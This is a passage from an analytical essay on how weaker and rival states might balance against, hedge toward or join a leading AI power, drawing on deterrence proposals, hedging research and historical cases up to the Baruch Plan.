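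This claim is about rivals such as the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others while nuclear deterrence still held. Indonesia has as much to fear from subnuclear dominance as from a monopoly, but it could not credibly threaten the leader's project to prevent either.

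Under MAIM, China would be bargaining with a state whose lead it could interrupt, so it could demand limits on the leading project in return for not sabotaging it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. They also want each side to make clear what it would not tolerate, and to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI.

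Two nuclear precedents are cited for preventive action. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both weaker states ended up with nuclear weapons. The precedents show that fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider an attack, but they are poor evidence that a government would carry one out.

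Katzke and Futerman reach a similar warning by starting from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. A Chinese government that fitted this description would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might prefer a limited attack, with some risk of escalation, to permanent subjection. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because a decisive advantage would leave its forces unable to deter the United States afterwards.

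Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might escape this danger. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, but then the leader could not be confident of victory. The argument is strong against anyone who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage and also expects China to remain passive. It is much weaker if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, since China could then lose the race and remain independent.

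Whether the two sides could agree to stop depends on what each most wants. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the model's equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Adding decisive weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only once the model includes accumulating dangers, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

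Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to winning alone and races only because it expects the other to race. In their account, winning is worse because the winner might lose control of its AI system, or whoever ran the system might seize power at home. A government that discounts those dangers is in Root's game, where a promise of restraint means little. For a government that takes them seriously, an agreement that inspectors can verify may be enough. Neither model shows how seriously the Chinese or US government takes these dangers.

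### How likely a preventive attack is

Most of the analysts who have examined the question closely think an attack improbable. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables on which the RAND analysis rests:

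- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well an attack, or some other preventive step, would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

All four have to be unfavourable before war looks attractive. A government would have to believe that AI was about to leave it at the mercy of a hostile state, that force would prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into the general war it most feared. The danger of war is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to risk war.

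Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The most plausible attack is therefore by the leader on a weaker state that has nearly caught up. This should worry any government considering a rival programme, which would be most likely to provoke an attack just before it began to offer protection. China could use its nuclear weapons to deter such an attack. A coalition of middle powers without nuclear weapons would be much more exposed, unless Britain or France agreed to protect it.

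MAIM has drawn criticism since RAND published a commentary on it, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), within days of the original proposal. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible because neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either government would have good enough intelligence to justify a war, or would know when to start one, because no obvious threshold separates tolerable from intolerable progress.

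Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack and so had no need to strike early. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike early, on ambiguous evidence. He proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI, and that they make their own systems and societies harder to cripple. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. If the leader followed this advice, war would become less likely, but its rivals would also lose one of their few means of checking it.

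These criticisms count most against open attack. A state could interfere covertly at much less risk, and without being certain that its rival was about to succeed. It is unclear whether this would achieve more than a delay. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine a war between nuclear powers over activity that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

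Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Burdette and Demelash that the danger of an attack will stay low. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take the same risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States. Even a small chance of war between nuclear powers gives the leader a reason to offer its rivals more in a settlement than their AI alone would get them.

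### Whether states would see the danger in time

All of these forms of balancing except a last-minute attack take years, so weaker states would need early warning. To act together, they would also need to agree on what they were seeing. AI makes both difficult. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that AI has no equivalent of the missile counts that Cold War governments used to judge one another. Progress is hidden in data, private code and company computers. She considers the long period of uncertainty before AGI more dangerous than its arrival, because governments will be guessing at one another's strength and intentions throughout. Waltz (2000) noted that even with conventional forces, comparing strength becomes harder as the number of competing powers grows.

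Gradual progress in AI would not guarantee that weaker states balance against the leader. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through a thousand small steps, and thinks this will reduce any temptation to attack. It would also give other states time to form coalitions and build rival programmes. But perhaps no single step would alarm ten governments enough to fund a response, and each would have an excuse to leave the job to the others. A sudden leap would alarm them all, but perhaps too late for anything except threats and sabotage.

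The reply is that China, the most important balancer, will be watching. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats China as a competent state with advanced espionage and doubts that American projects are secure enough to keep it out. If the final advance takes months or years, China would have time to respond. Kreps adds that outsiders can learn something from a project's computing power and energy use. China is also large enough to act without first persuading Indonesia or Brazil.

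China's leaders might have good intelligence on an American project and still doubt that it would lead to superintelligence. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will get there. Most other governments could not follow the project at all. Kenya's government, for example, would have to rely largely on what Washington, Beijing or the companies chose to tell it, and each of them would have an interest in whether Kenya became alarmed.

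## The case that weaker states would hedge

A government that cannot tell how fast AI is advancing, or whether the leader will keep its word, has reason to put off both joining and balancing. It can buy the leader's AI, keep a second supplier and avoid commitments it could not undo. Several Southeast Asian states have dealt with the United States and China in roughly this way since the 1990s, and much of the research on hedging is about them.

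### What counts as hedging

The term "hedging" comes from finance, where an investor gives up some profit to limit a possible loss. Kuik (2008), in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?*, applies it to a smaller state only if the state pursues two sets of policies at once. With the first, it seeks returns from the stronger power through trade, regular talks and support for some of that power's foreign policy. With the second, it prepares for things to go wrong by keeping other powers involved in the region, so that nobody dominates the region, and by strengthening its own defences without naming an enemy.

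Malaysia followed both sets of policies towards China. Its trade with China grew from $2.4 billion in 1995 to $19.3 billion in 2004, it moved closer to China's position on the South China Sea, and the two countries signed a defence memorandum in 2005. Malaysia also kept its defence ties with the United States, Britain and Australia. Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister until 2003, would not balance openly because he thought that naming a country as a future enemy would make it a present one. Singapore was just as keen to trade with China but refused to defer to it politically.

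In *Meeting the China challenge* (2005), Goh described hedging as a middle position that spares a state from choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. In *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* (The Asan Forum, 2016), she called this triangular hedging and distinguished it from dyadic hedging, in which a state manages its relationship with a single power. Indonesia can practice triangular hedging today because the United States and China both supply AI. If one of them gained a very large lead, Indonesia might be limited to dyadic hedging. It would use the leader's models while making sure that its tax offices and power grid could run without them.

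Lim and Cooper argue in *Reassessing Hedging* that both accounts are too loose. Their own definition excludes anything that doesn't reduce a state's security, which rules out most trade and diplomacy. In their view, a state hedges only when its signals leave the great powers unsure how far it shares their security interests. The state then gains freedom of action but gives up some of the protection that a clear commitment would bring.

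Scholars using these definitions disagree about whether, and how much, Vietnam hedges. Vietnam disputes islands and waters with China, which placed an oil rig in Vietnam's exclusive economic zone in 2014. During the crisis Vietnam joined an American-led programme against weapons proliferation but kept talking to Beijing through party and military channels. It has bought six submarines from Russia, and as of 2016 it allowed American warships one port visit a year. Haacke's *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* compares how scholars have classified such behaviour. Kuik considers Vietnam a heavy hedger. Lim and Cooper do not think it is hedging, because it signalled its alignment with the United States more clearly as its dispute with China worsened. Goh replies that Vietnam has worked harder than any of its neighbours to keep relations with China steady, and calls it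 a relatively weak hedger that turns to the United States only under duress. Vietnam has since widened its options by forming nine new comprehensive strategic partnerships in three years, according to 9DASHLINE's *Southeast Asia deepens hedging amid Trump 2.0 turbulence*.

Haacke objects that Kuik's definition covers every mixture between pure balancing and pure bandwagoning, so Kuik unsurprisingly finds hedgers nearly everywhere. Under that definition, the prediction that weaker states would hedge against an AI leader is almost certain to come true, so it is not very informative. Lim and Cooper's test is more informative, but as Goh reads it, a treaty ally cannot really hedge. That would exclude Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, although any of them could rely on the United States for defence and still keep Chinese or European AI in reserve. A useful forecast has to specify which alternative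 a state would keep and what it would give up to keep it.

Haacke would also reserve "hedging" for responses to risks, meaning possible harm, and use "balancing" for responses to threats that a government already recognises. By this standard, China would be balancing against an American AI leader even while it bought American chips. Indonesia or Kenya, with no settled view of the leader's intentions, would be more typical hedgers.

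### The value of an open choice

Kuik's later definition, on a Carnegie Endowment page (2024), describes hedging as seeking insurance when both the stakes and the uncertainty are high. An AI settlement would fit those conditions unusually well. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, adds that joining a technological bloc has costs that a state cannot recover, because it must adopt the bloc's standards, reorganise its supply chains and change its regulations. When a mistake is hard to undo, postponing the decision can be worth some sacrifice. Economists call the benefit of waiting option value.

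Suppose a country puts the chance that the leader will keep its word at 60 percent. Joining now is worth 100 to the country if the leader keeps its word and −80 if it does not, because by then the country has closed its own AI programme and cannot easily leave. Refusing is worth 20 either way. If the country waits, it buys the leader's AI on short contracts and maintains a fallback, which lowers its payoff by 10. It then finds out whether the leader is reliable and joins or refuses accordingly.

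Joining now is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−80) = 28 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (100 − 10) + 0.4 × (20 − 10) = 58. The numbers are invented, but in this example waiting is worth more because the country that waits never suffers the loss of 80. Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily that gain could disappear.

| Assumption | Join now | Refuse now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs 10 and the offer stays open | 28 | 20 | 58 |
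| Waiting costs 50 | 28 | 20 | 18 |
| The country learns nothing by waiting | 28 | 20 | 18 |
| The leader closes the offer to states that wait | 28 | 20 | 10 |
| The leader closes the offer and makes members give up their fallbacks | 12 | 20 | 10 |

Waiting remains the best choice until the loss from it exceeds 40. Rapid progress in AI could push the loss past that point, since the country would miss more growth each year and face attackers with better tools. If progress were slow, the country would lose little by waiting a few years.

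A leader that wanted to discourage hedging could give states a deadline. In the example, waiting still beats joining if the country sees at least a 38 percent chance that the leader will admit it after the deadline. A leader that depends on Dutch chipmaking machines would probably admit the Netherlands late, so the Dutch could wait with some confidence, but Kenya could not, because the leader would hardly notice its absence.

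In the last row the leader also demands exclusivity, so a member has no other supplier if the leader breaks its word. That raises the loss from 80 to 120, and the country in the example does best to refuse. Only states that put the leader's reliability above about 64 percent would still join. An exclusive offer would therefore drive away the more doubtful states, which is a poor result for a leader whose main purpose is to reassure them.

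The most doubtful assumption may be that a country would learn something by waiting. The leader's good conduct while it still needs partners would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. States that waited would learn more about the speed of AI progress and whether a second supplier was keeping up.

The example needs different numbers for China. Refusing would be worth much more than 20 because China has its own AI industry, and it could lose far more than 80 from a broken promise, so it would probably refuse under every assumption in the table.

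### Strategies proposed for middle powers

Think tanks have begun to turn this reasoning into advice. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches for states that cannot lead in AI but do not want to give in entirely:

- Specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan has with the chipmaker TSMC.
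- Align with the United States or China. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for American models and data centres.
- Share sovereignty by pooling money, research and rules with other states, as the European Union does.
- Hedge by combining American, Chinese, European and domestic systems, so that the state can switch between them.

Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. It advises aligned states to put the terms of access in writing, keep engineers who can evaluate foreign systems, and preserve a way out. A state that took this advice would be hedging in Kuik's sense, so aligning and hedging differ partly in degree.

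Hedging in Chatham House's sense is demanding. Ministries need contracts that let them change suppliers, staff who can make American cloud services work with Chinese hardware, and money set aside for a sudden cut-off. Chatham House recommends hedging for technically skilled states that face no immediate threat to their existence, and names Singapore and Japan. Japan is an awkward example because it depends on the American guarantee against China, so it can diversify its software much more freely than its defence. Kenya could download open-weight models, whose files anyone may copy and run, but would find it harder to pay for the specialists that hedging requires.

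Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea continue to buy American AI but keep alternatives where they matter most, an approach it calls modular sovereignty. They would pool the most expensive work, such as large training runs and data centres, and each would control how it used the results. Brookings advises them to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a system's operator and legal jurisdiction matter more than its price. Governments could support the effort by being customers. Public bodies in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, two hundred times the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

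Brookings acknowledges the limits of its plan. Japan's Noetra project, the proposed starting point, has investment from 44 companies and organisations but intends to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so Washington could still obstruct it. The whole effort would need several hundred billion dollars, but the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Noetra does not expect its main robotics model until around 2030. In terms of the example, waiting would be expensive for these countries, and they would not have their fallback for several years.

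They might also provoke the leader. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to chip licences or use its security ties to discourage countries from taking part. A draft American letter reported in August 2026 would bar Pax Silica members from conflicting groups. Kazakhstan belonged to both Pax Silica and WAICO at the time. The letter's wording is broad enough that Japan would have to ask whether the ban covered a project with Europe and South Korea.

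Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours a smaller coalition of a few countries, each contributing a part that the others lack. In photonics for AI chips, for instance, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies specialise in different components. Such a group would take fewer resources to form than the Brookings coalition. It would protect its members' place in one supply chain, but it would not give them an alternative to the leader's models.

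Tran goes further and argues that states between the two superpowers, which Tran calls technological swing states, can gain influence from their position. Each of Tran's three cases follows a different strategy, and South Korea's is to delay. South Korea was expected to make over 60 percent of the world's memory chips in 2025 and sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for security. When Washington tightened export controls, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their factories in China. The waivers gave both companies time to decide where to invest.

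Singapore works with each power on particular subjects, such as data rules or cybersecurity. Its strengths are in digital services and standards, so it can change partners more easily than a country with billions of dollars invested in chip factories. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

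Tran's argument about brokerage depends on AI systems being hard to inspect. If Washington and Beijing cannot verify each other's claims, both may value audits and certificates from a third country that they trust. This is plausible, and Singapore has the institutions for it, but Tran describes no case in which both superpowers accepted such a certificate for their most advanced systems. The Korean example also shows how weak a hedger's position can be, because the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke the waivers. A broker also needs both sides to want its help, and a state that pulled far ahead would have less reason to care whether Singapore could reassure its rival.

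### How hedging can fail

States that hedge sometimes suffer badly. Korolev (2025), in *When Hedging Fails*, counts hedging as successful if a state keeps both its territory and its freedom to make its own decisions. Malaysia and Vietnam succeeded by this standard, while the Philippines only partly succeeded, since it gave up some of that freedom for closer security ties. Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych failed, and both countries ended up balancing against Russia after serious losses.

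Korolev attributes the difference to how uncertain the contest between the great powers is, whether the smaller state has protection to fall back on, and how prudent its leaders are. Hedging is easiest while the contest is undecided. As the contest hardens, each great power presses the smaller states to choose, and a misjudgement does more damage. Korolev used five cases and picked them partly for their outcomes, so they can show that this explanation is possible but not how often hedging fails. Georgia is also a debatable example of hedging, since it openly sought NATO membership and would hardly pass Lim and Cooper's test of ambiguity.

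A contest over AI could harden in the same way, and both sides might then distrust hedgers. Chatham House warns that a state that buys from American, Chinese and European suppliers may arouse suspicion in all three, especially over defence and critical infrastructure. Southeast Asia's experience is more encouraging. Singapore, which hosts American warships, has held regular defence talks with China since 2008, and Indonesia has exercised with both navies. But a port visit reveals few secrets, and an AI leader that feared the theft of its best model would have more reason to keep it out of a data centre full of Chinese equipment. Hedgers might therefore get ordinary commercial AI from both sides but not the most advanced systems.

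Hedgers also pay twice, once for the leader's AI and again for a fallback they may never use. The same is true of any insurance, and open-weight models have made this kind cheaper. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain, although a country still needs chips and electricity to run them. Australia's loss of access in June 2026 suggests that countries that join still need a fallback. Kuik had earlier made a similar point about military alliances in *Impossible trinity drives geoeconomic hedging in Southeast Asia*. He concedes that hedging has drawbacks and may not last, but argues that, while no clear threat exists, it protects smaller states from being abandoned by the United States.

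The danger of hedging that is most specific to AI is that the leader may pull ahead before the hedgers have decided, which would leave a second supplier of little use. For a state that controls no chokepoint, this is a strong argument for joining early, provided that the leader would still honour its promises to early members once it was ahead. Otherwise, early members would be no safer than the states that had waited.

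## How states responded to earlier leading powers

Earlier governments also had to decide how to treat a leading power before they knew how strong it would become. For most of the twentieth century, scholars drew their evidence from Europe, where Spain, France and Germany each tried to dominate the continent and met a coalition of other great powers. Since the 1990s, historians and political scientists have examined alliances more systematically and looked beyond Europe, and they have found much less support for the idea that weaker states usually combine against a leader.

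### Leaders on land and at sea

In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Jack Levy and William Thompson statistically analysed how Europe's great powers behaved from 1495 onwards. They report that these states systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, meaning dominance over the rest of Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. If the same pattern held for AI, states would put up little resistance to a leader with a modest lead and much more to one with an overwhelming lead.

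The pattern at sea was almost the reverse. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) covers five centuries of the global maritime system, whose leader has the strongest navy and usually the largest trading economy. Great powers formed coalitions against that leader much less often than against land powers in Europe. As naval power became more concentrated, these coalitions became fewer and smaller, and alliances with the leader were larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

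Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can occupy territory, depose a government and impose a new political system. A sea power usually has a small army and wants access to markets more than land, so other states may resent its terms of trade without fearing for their existence. They may also want its help against a neighbour, a share of its prosperity or a place on the winning side. The Netherlands was the leading sea power in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and Levy and Thompson place the United States in the same group.

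These findings concern only great powers. Levy and Thompson write that sea powers did not generally violate the territory of other leading powers "in more developed areas". Elsewhere, Britain colonised Kenya and the Netherlands colonised Indonesia. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a chokepoint therefore have little reason to be reassured by this history.

Sea powers did not get on well with each other either. Levy and Thompson argue that they threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, and England and the Netherlands fought three naval wars between 1652 and 1674. China and the United States compete for the same kind of power in AI, so their relationship may resemble the Anglo-Dutch rivalry more than it resembles Britain's relations with Austria.

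### Whether an AI leader would resemble a sea power

An AI leader could grow rich by selling access to its models without governing its customers, much as Britain profited from trade with countries it did not rule. *Sea Power*, a Mercatus Center study, argues that naval power is concentrated in fewer states than land power because navies have high fixed costs and need a lot of capital. Data on over two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries support the study's model. An AI leader might owe its lead to similar economics, since frontier AI requires enormous spending before the first customer can use it. But the model also predicts cycles and periodic bursts of arms competition, so a concentrated lead in AI may not prevent arms races.

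The comparison with Britain is weaker on what the leader could do inside other countries. Britain's navy was less alarming because it could not reach Vienna or Moscow. AI has no such limit, and it could strengthen the leader's army as much as its navy. Levy and Thompson hold that states care most about their territory and their constitution. An AI leader could threaten China's constitution by interfering in its politics, without sending soldiers across the border.

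Japan and the Netherlands would probably see an American AI leader as a sea power, since they already rely on the United States against nearer dangers. China and Russia would have reason to treat it as a land power if it seemed able to disarm them or overthrow their governments. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, they would have less to fear and more reason to tolerate the leader, as other great powers tolerated Britain. The leader could reassure them, probably more with believable limits on political interference and on threats to nuclear forces than with cheap access to chips.

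### Leaders outside modern Europe

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) uses eight case studies to test Waltz's claim that hegemony has always led to balance. They cover the Middle East during the rise of Assyria (900 to 600 BCE), the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

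Kaufman and his co-editors found that the outcome in case after case was hegemony, which they define as effective control by one state over another's foreign policy. They class a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. They count a state as balancing only if it acts to check whichever state might dominate the whole system, by forming alliances, building up its own strength or copying the leader's methods. To give balance-of-power theory a fair chance, they also looked for failed attempts at balancing.

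Kaufman and colleagues define balancing differently from Walt, which affects how one would classify America's allies. If Japan signed an American AI settlement to check China, Walt would call this balancing against the nearer threat, while Kaufman and colleagues would call it bandwagoning with the potential hegemon.

Several of the reasons they give for failed balancing would apply to AI. Each state leaves the effort to others, and states may be unsure which strong state is most dangerous. Powerful groups at home often resist the reforms needed to catch up. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on ancient China, emphasises that an expanding state can exploit these weaknesses by buying off its rivals separately and bribing their officials. The kingdom of Qin conquered the last of its six major rivals in 221 BCE.

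Resistance to Assyria replaced one dominant state with another. In 612 BCE the Babylonians and Medes destroyed Nineveh, the Assyrian capital, and Babylon took over much of the empire.

Kaufman and colleagues point out that empires grow larger and more stable when their rulers find better ways to govern, and that a new method of administration can change an international system quickly. AI could be such a method. Europe's balance of power survived partly because Russia and the United States entered from the edges and opposed the states that threatened to dominate. No great power remains outside the AI contest to do the same. India might grow into that role, but it would start far behind.

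East Asia's history is more encouraging for states that join. David Kang attributes the region's stability to China's power, to trade and to ideas about China's higher rank. Under the Ming dynasty, Korea acknowledged that rank and sent tribute but kept its own king and government. Vietnam had a similar arrangement, although Ming armies occupied it from 1407 to 1427. An AI leader could offer trade and protection, but few governments today would accept a permanently lower rank as natural.

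*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the combined evidence. States sometimes balance against a leading power, but this does not mean that a balance will result. The ancient cases need careful interpretation because farmland was the main source of wealth in most of these societies, so each conquest made the next one easier. A self-reinforcing AI lead would grow in a similar way.

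### Hiding, appealing to rules and binding the strong

The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that balancing was uncommon even in Europe. He examined three centuries and found that states often hid from a threat, for instance by staying neutral. Some tried to remove the source of conflict through law or a new institution, which he called transcending. Others joined the stronger side.

During a crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, some of the smallest German states appealed to international law and tried to form their own union, because they could not stop Austria or Prussia by force. After Peter the Great defeated the Swedish army, smaller powers joined Russia to get a share of Sweden's empire. Even William III, the chief opponent of Louis XIV, agreed with him to divide the Spanish inheritance.

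Schroeder's work on alliances also describes states that allied with a strong power to restrain it. Austria did this with Russia after 1815. When the Greeks revolted against Ottoman rule in 1821, the Austrian minister Metternich helped persuade Tsar Alexander not to go to war for them. Alexander died in 1825, and his successor attacked the Ottomans in 1828. Britain or Japan might join an AI settlement to gain this kind of influence, but it could depend just as much on who governed the leading state.

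Schroeder's findings and those of Levy and Thompson could both be true, because a few great powers can form a coalition against a leader while most other states hide, wait or join the leader. Levy and Thompson studied only great powers, but many of Schroeder's examples concern smaller states, whose behaviour is better evidence of how Kenya or Indonesia would respond to an AI leader.

Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman disputed Schroeder's interpretation in *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995), an exchange of letters. They argued that most of the states he studied had reacted sensibly to external threats, as realist theories generally assume, and that Waltz himself expected some states to fail to balance. But they accepted that Waltz's theory has a problem if states rarely balance. Schroeder replied that a theory compatible with every choice explains nothing.

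Schroeder was right that such a theory is hard to disprove, but the Elmans' point about capability is useful for a forecast. The small German states turned to law because they lacked armies. Kaufman and colleagues note a similar distinction among balance-of-power theorists, who expect the strongest states and those nearest the leader to balance, and the weakest to hide or join. States in between are likely to hedge and encourage others to balance.

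### The United States after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no rival of comparable strength, but the other major powers formed no military alliance against it. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, Paul (2005) argues that this was because none of them feared for its existence as a sovereign state. He also argues that some of them turned to soft balancing instead, forming temporary coalitions and bargaining at the United Nations, when the United States intervened in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003.

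Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers were already using institutions, economic measures and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. He thought these efforts could prepare the way for hard balancing, meaning arms build-ups and military alliances, if the Bush administration continued its aggressive unilateral military policies.

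Critics doubted that soft balancing was balancing at all. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander argued in 2005 that much of it was ordinary diplomatic friction. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) proposed a stricter test, under which an action counts as soft balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They compared soft balancing with four other explanations (economic interest, regional security, policy disagreement and domestic politics) in the four cases its supporters cited most, and found no empirical basis for the soft balancing explanation.

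Brooks and Wohlforth also recalled that in the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. Nobody concluded that these allies had become rivals of the United States. Events after 2005 in the four cases give each side some support.

| Case in Brooks and Wohlforth | Later events |
|---|---|
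| Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme | Russia joined the 2015 agreement that limited the programme, but used Iranian drones against Ukraine from 2022 |
| Russia's partnerships with India and China | India moved closer to the United States in the 2010s; China and Russia declared a partnership with "no limits" in 2022, without a promise of mutual defence |
| European military coordination | NATO remained central, and Finland and Sweden joined it in 2023 and 2024 |
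| Opposition to the Iraq war | France returned to NATO's military command in 2009; Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 |

France and Germany led the opposition to the Iraq war in 2003 but never went on to hard balancing, so Brooks and Wohlforth were right about them. China is a harder case for their argument. It has increased its military spending every year since the mid-1990s and now has more warships than any other country. Much of this build-up serves regional aims, above all towards Taiwan, which fits one of Brooks and Wohlforth's alternative explanations. But China needs such large forces partly because the American navy might intervene, so its regional aims are hard to separate from its concern about American power.

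Pape was right that opposition could harden, but his explanation does not fit China well. China's build-up began before George W. Bush took office and continued under Barack Obama, who had opposed the Iraq war. Defense Priorities (2024), a think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, blames the pursuit of primacy itself for uniting America's adversaries. Cooperation between Russia and China partly supports this view, although neither has gone to war for the other.

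The most serious balancing came from China, which could grow fast enough to narrow the gap with the leader. It armed itself as it became rich, and no coalition of weaker states had to form first. This may be important for AI, because a leader whose advantage kept widening might never face a challenge of this kind.

America's allies had another reason to build up their own strength. Brooks and Wohlforth quote the realist John Mearsheimer, who thought that some allies became more independent after the Cold War because they feared the United States would be unreliable in a crisis. European governments have recently increased their defence spending partly for this reason. An Australian or Japanese AI model built as a reserve after the cut-off of June 2026 would fit the same explanation. A leader that mistook such a model for the start of a hostile coalition might punish the ally, which would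 confirm the ally's fear that the leader was unreliable.

### What weak states gained from soft balancing

Weak states have sometimes changed a leading power's behaviour through rules. Friedman and Long's *Soft Balancing in the Americas* examines Latin American opposition to US military intervention between 1898 and 1936. The region's governments could not defeat the United States, which often sent troops into their countries, so they tried to establish an international norm against such interventions.

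*Soft balancing in the regions* (Paul, He and Wivel, 2025) reports that Friedman and Long credit this effort with a major change in American policy that lasted from the 1930s into the 1950s and arguably longer. But the norm did not stop the United States from covertly helping to overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954. Kenya and Indonesia could seek a similar norm against cutting a country's hospitals off from AI, but they would find it hard to enforce against secret cyberattacks or quiet changes to a model.

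Soft balancing has also failed badly. Paul and colleagues count the attempts to restrain Germany, Italy and Japan through the League of Nations in the 1930s among the failures. Those governments wanted territory and were willing to fight for it, so disapproval did little to stop them. An AI leader that still cared about its reputation and its foreign customers would be easier to influence.

Paul and colleagues reserve the term "soft balancing" for concerted efforts to blunt or delegitimise a threatening policy, so they reject the charge that it is just everyday friction. They concede that the field still lacks a clear account of what does not count as soft balancing. Without one, supporters can find it in almost any disagreement with a leading state, and critics can attribute almost any example to something else.

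### How much the past can show about AI

Five centuries of data contain fewer independent tests than they seem to, because only a handful of states have led at sea and each year of British naval supremacy was closely connected to the year before. The United States is also the only modern superpower to have held such a wide lead, so it is hard to tell which responses came from its power and which from its distance, its democracy or its nuclear-armed rivals.

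Speed is a more serious problem for these comparisons. Britain built its naval lead over generations, in shipyards that foreign agents could watch, and even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949. Past coalitions also had time to fail and try again. The European powers began fighting revolutionary France in 1792 and saw several coalitions collapse before defeating Napoleon in 1814 and again in 1815. If an AI lead grew decisive within two or three years, weaker states might have time for only one attempt at a coalition.

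## An earlier offer refused: the Baruch Plan and Britain's bomb

When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to hand them and the industry behind them to an international authority. This is the closest precedent for an AI leader's settlement, because a state with a temporary monopoly on a decisive technology put written terms to its main rival, its allies and countries that had no prospect of building a bomb. The Soviet Union refused, while Britain voted for the plan and then started to build its own bomb.

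### What the United States offered

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and called for international control. The State Department asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, to work out how this could be done. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed the consultants.

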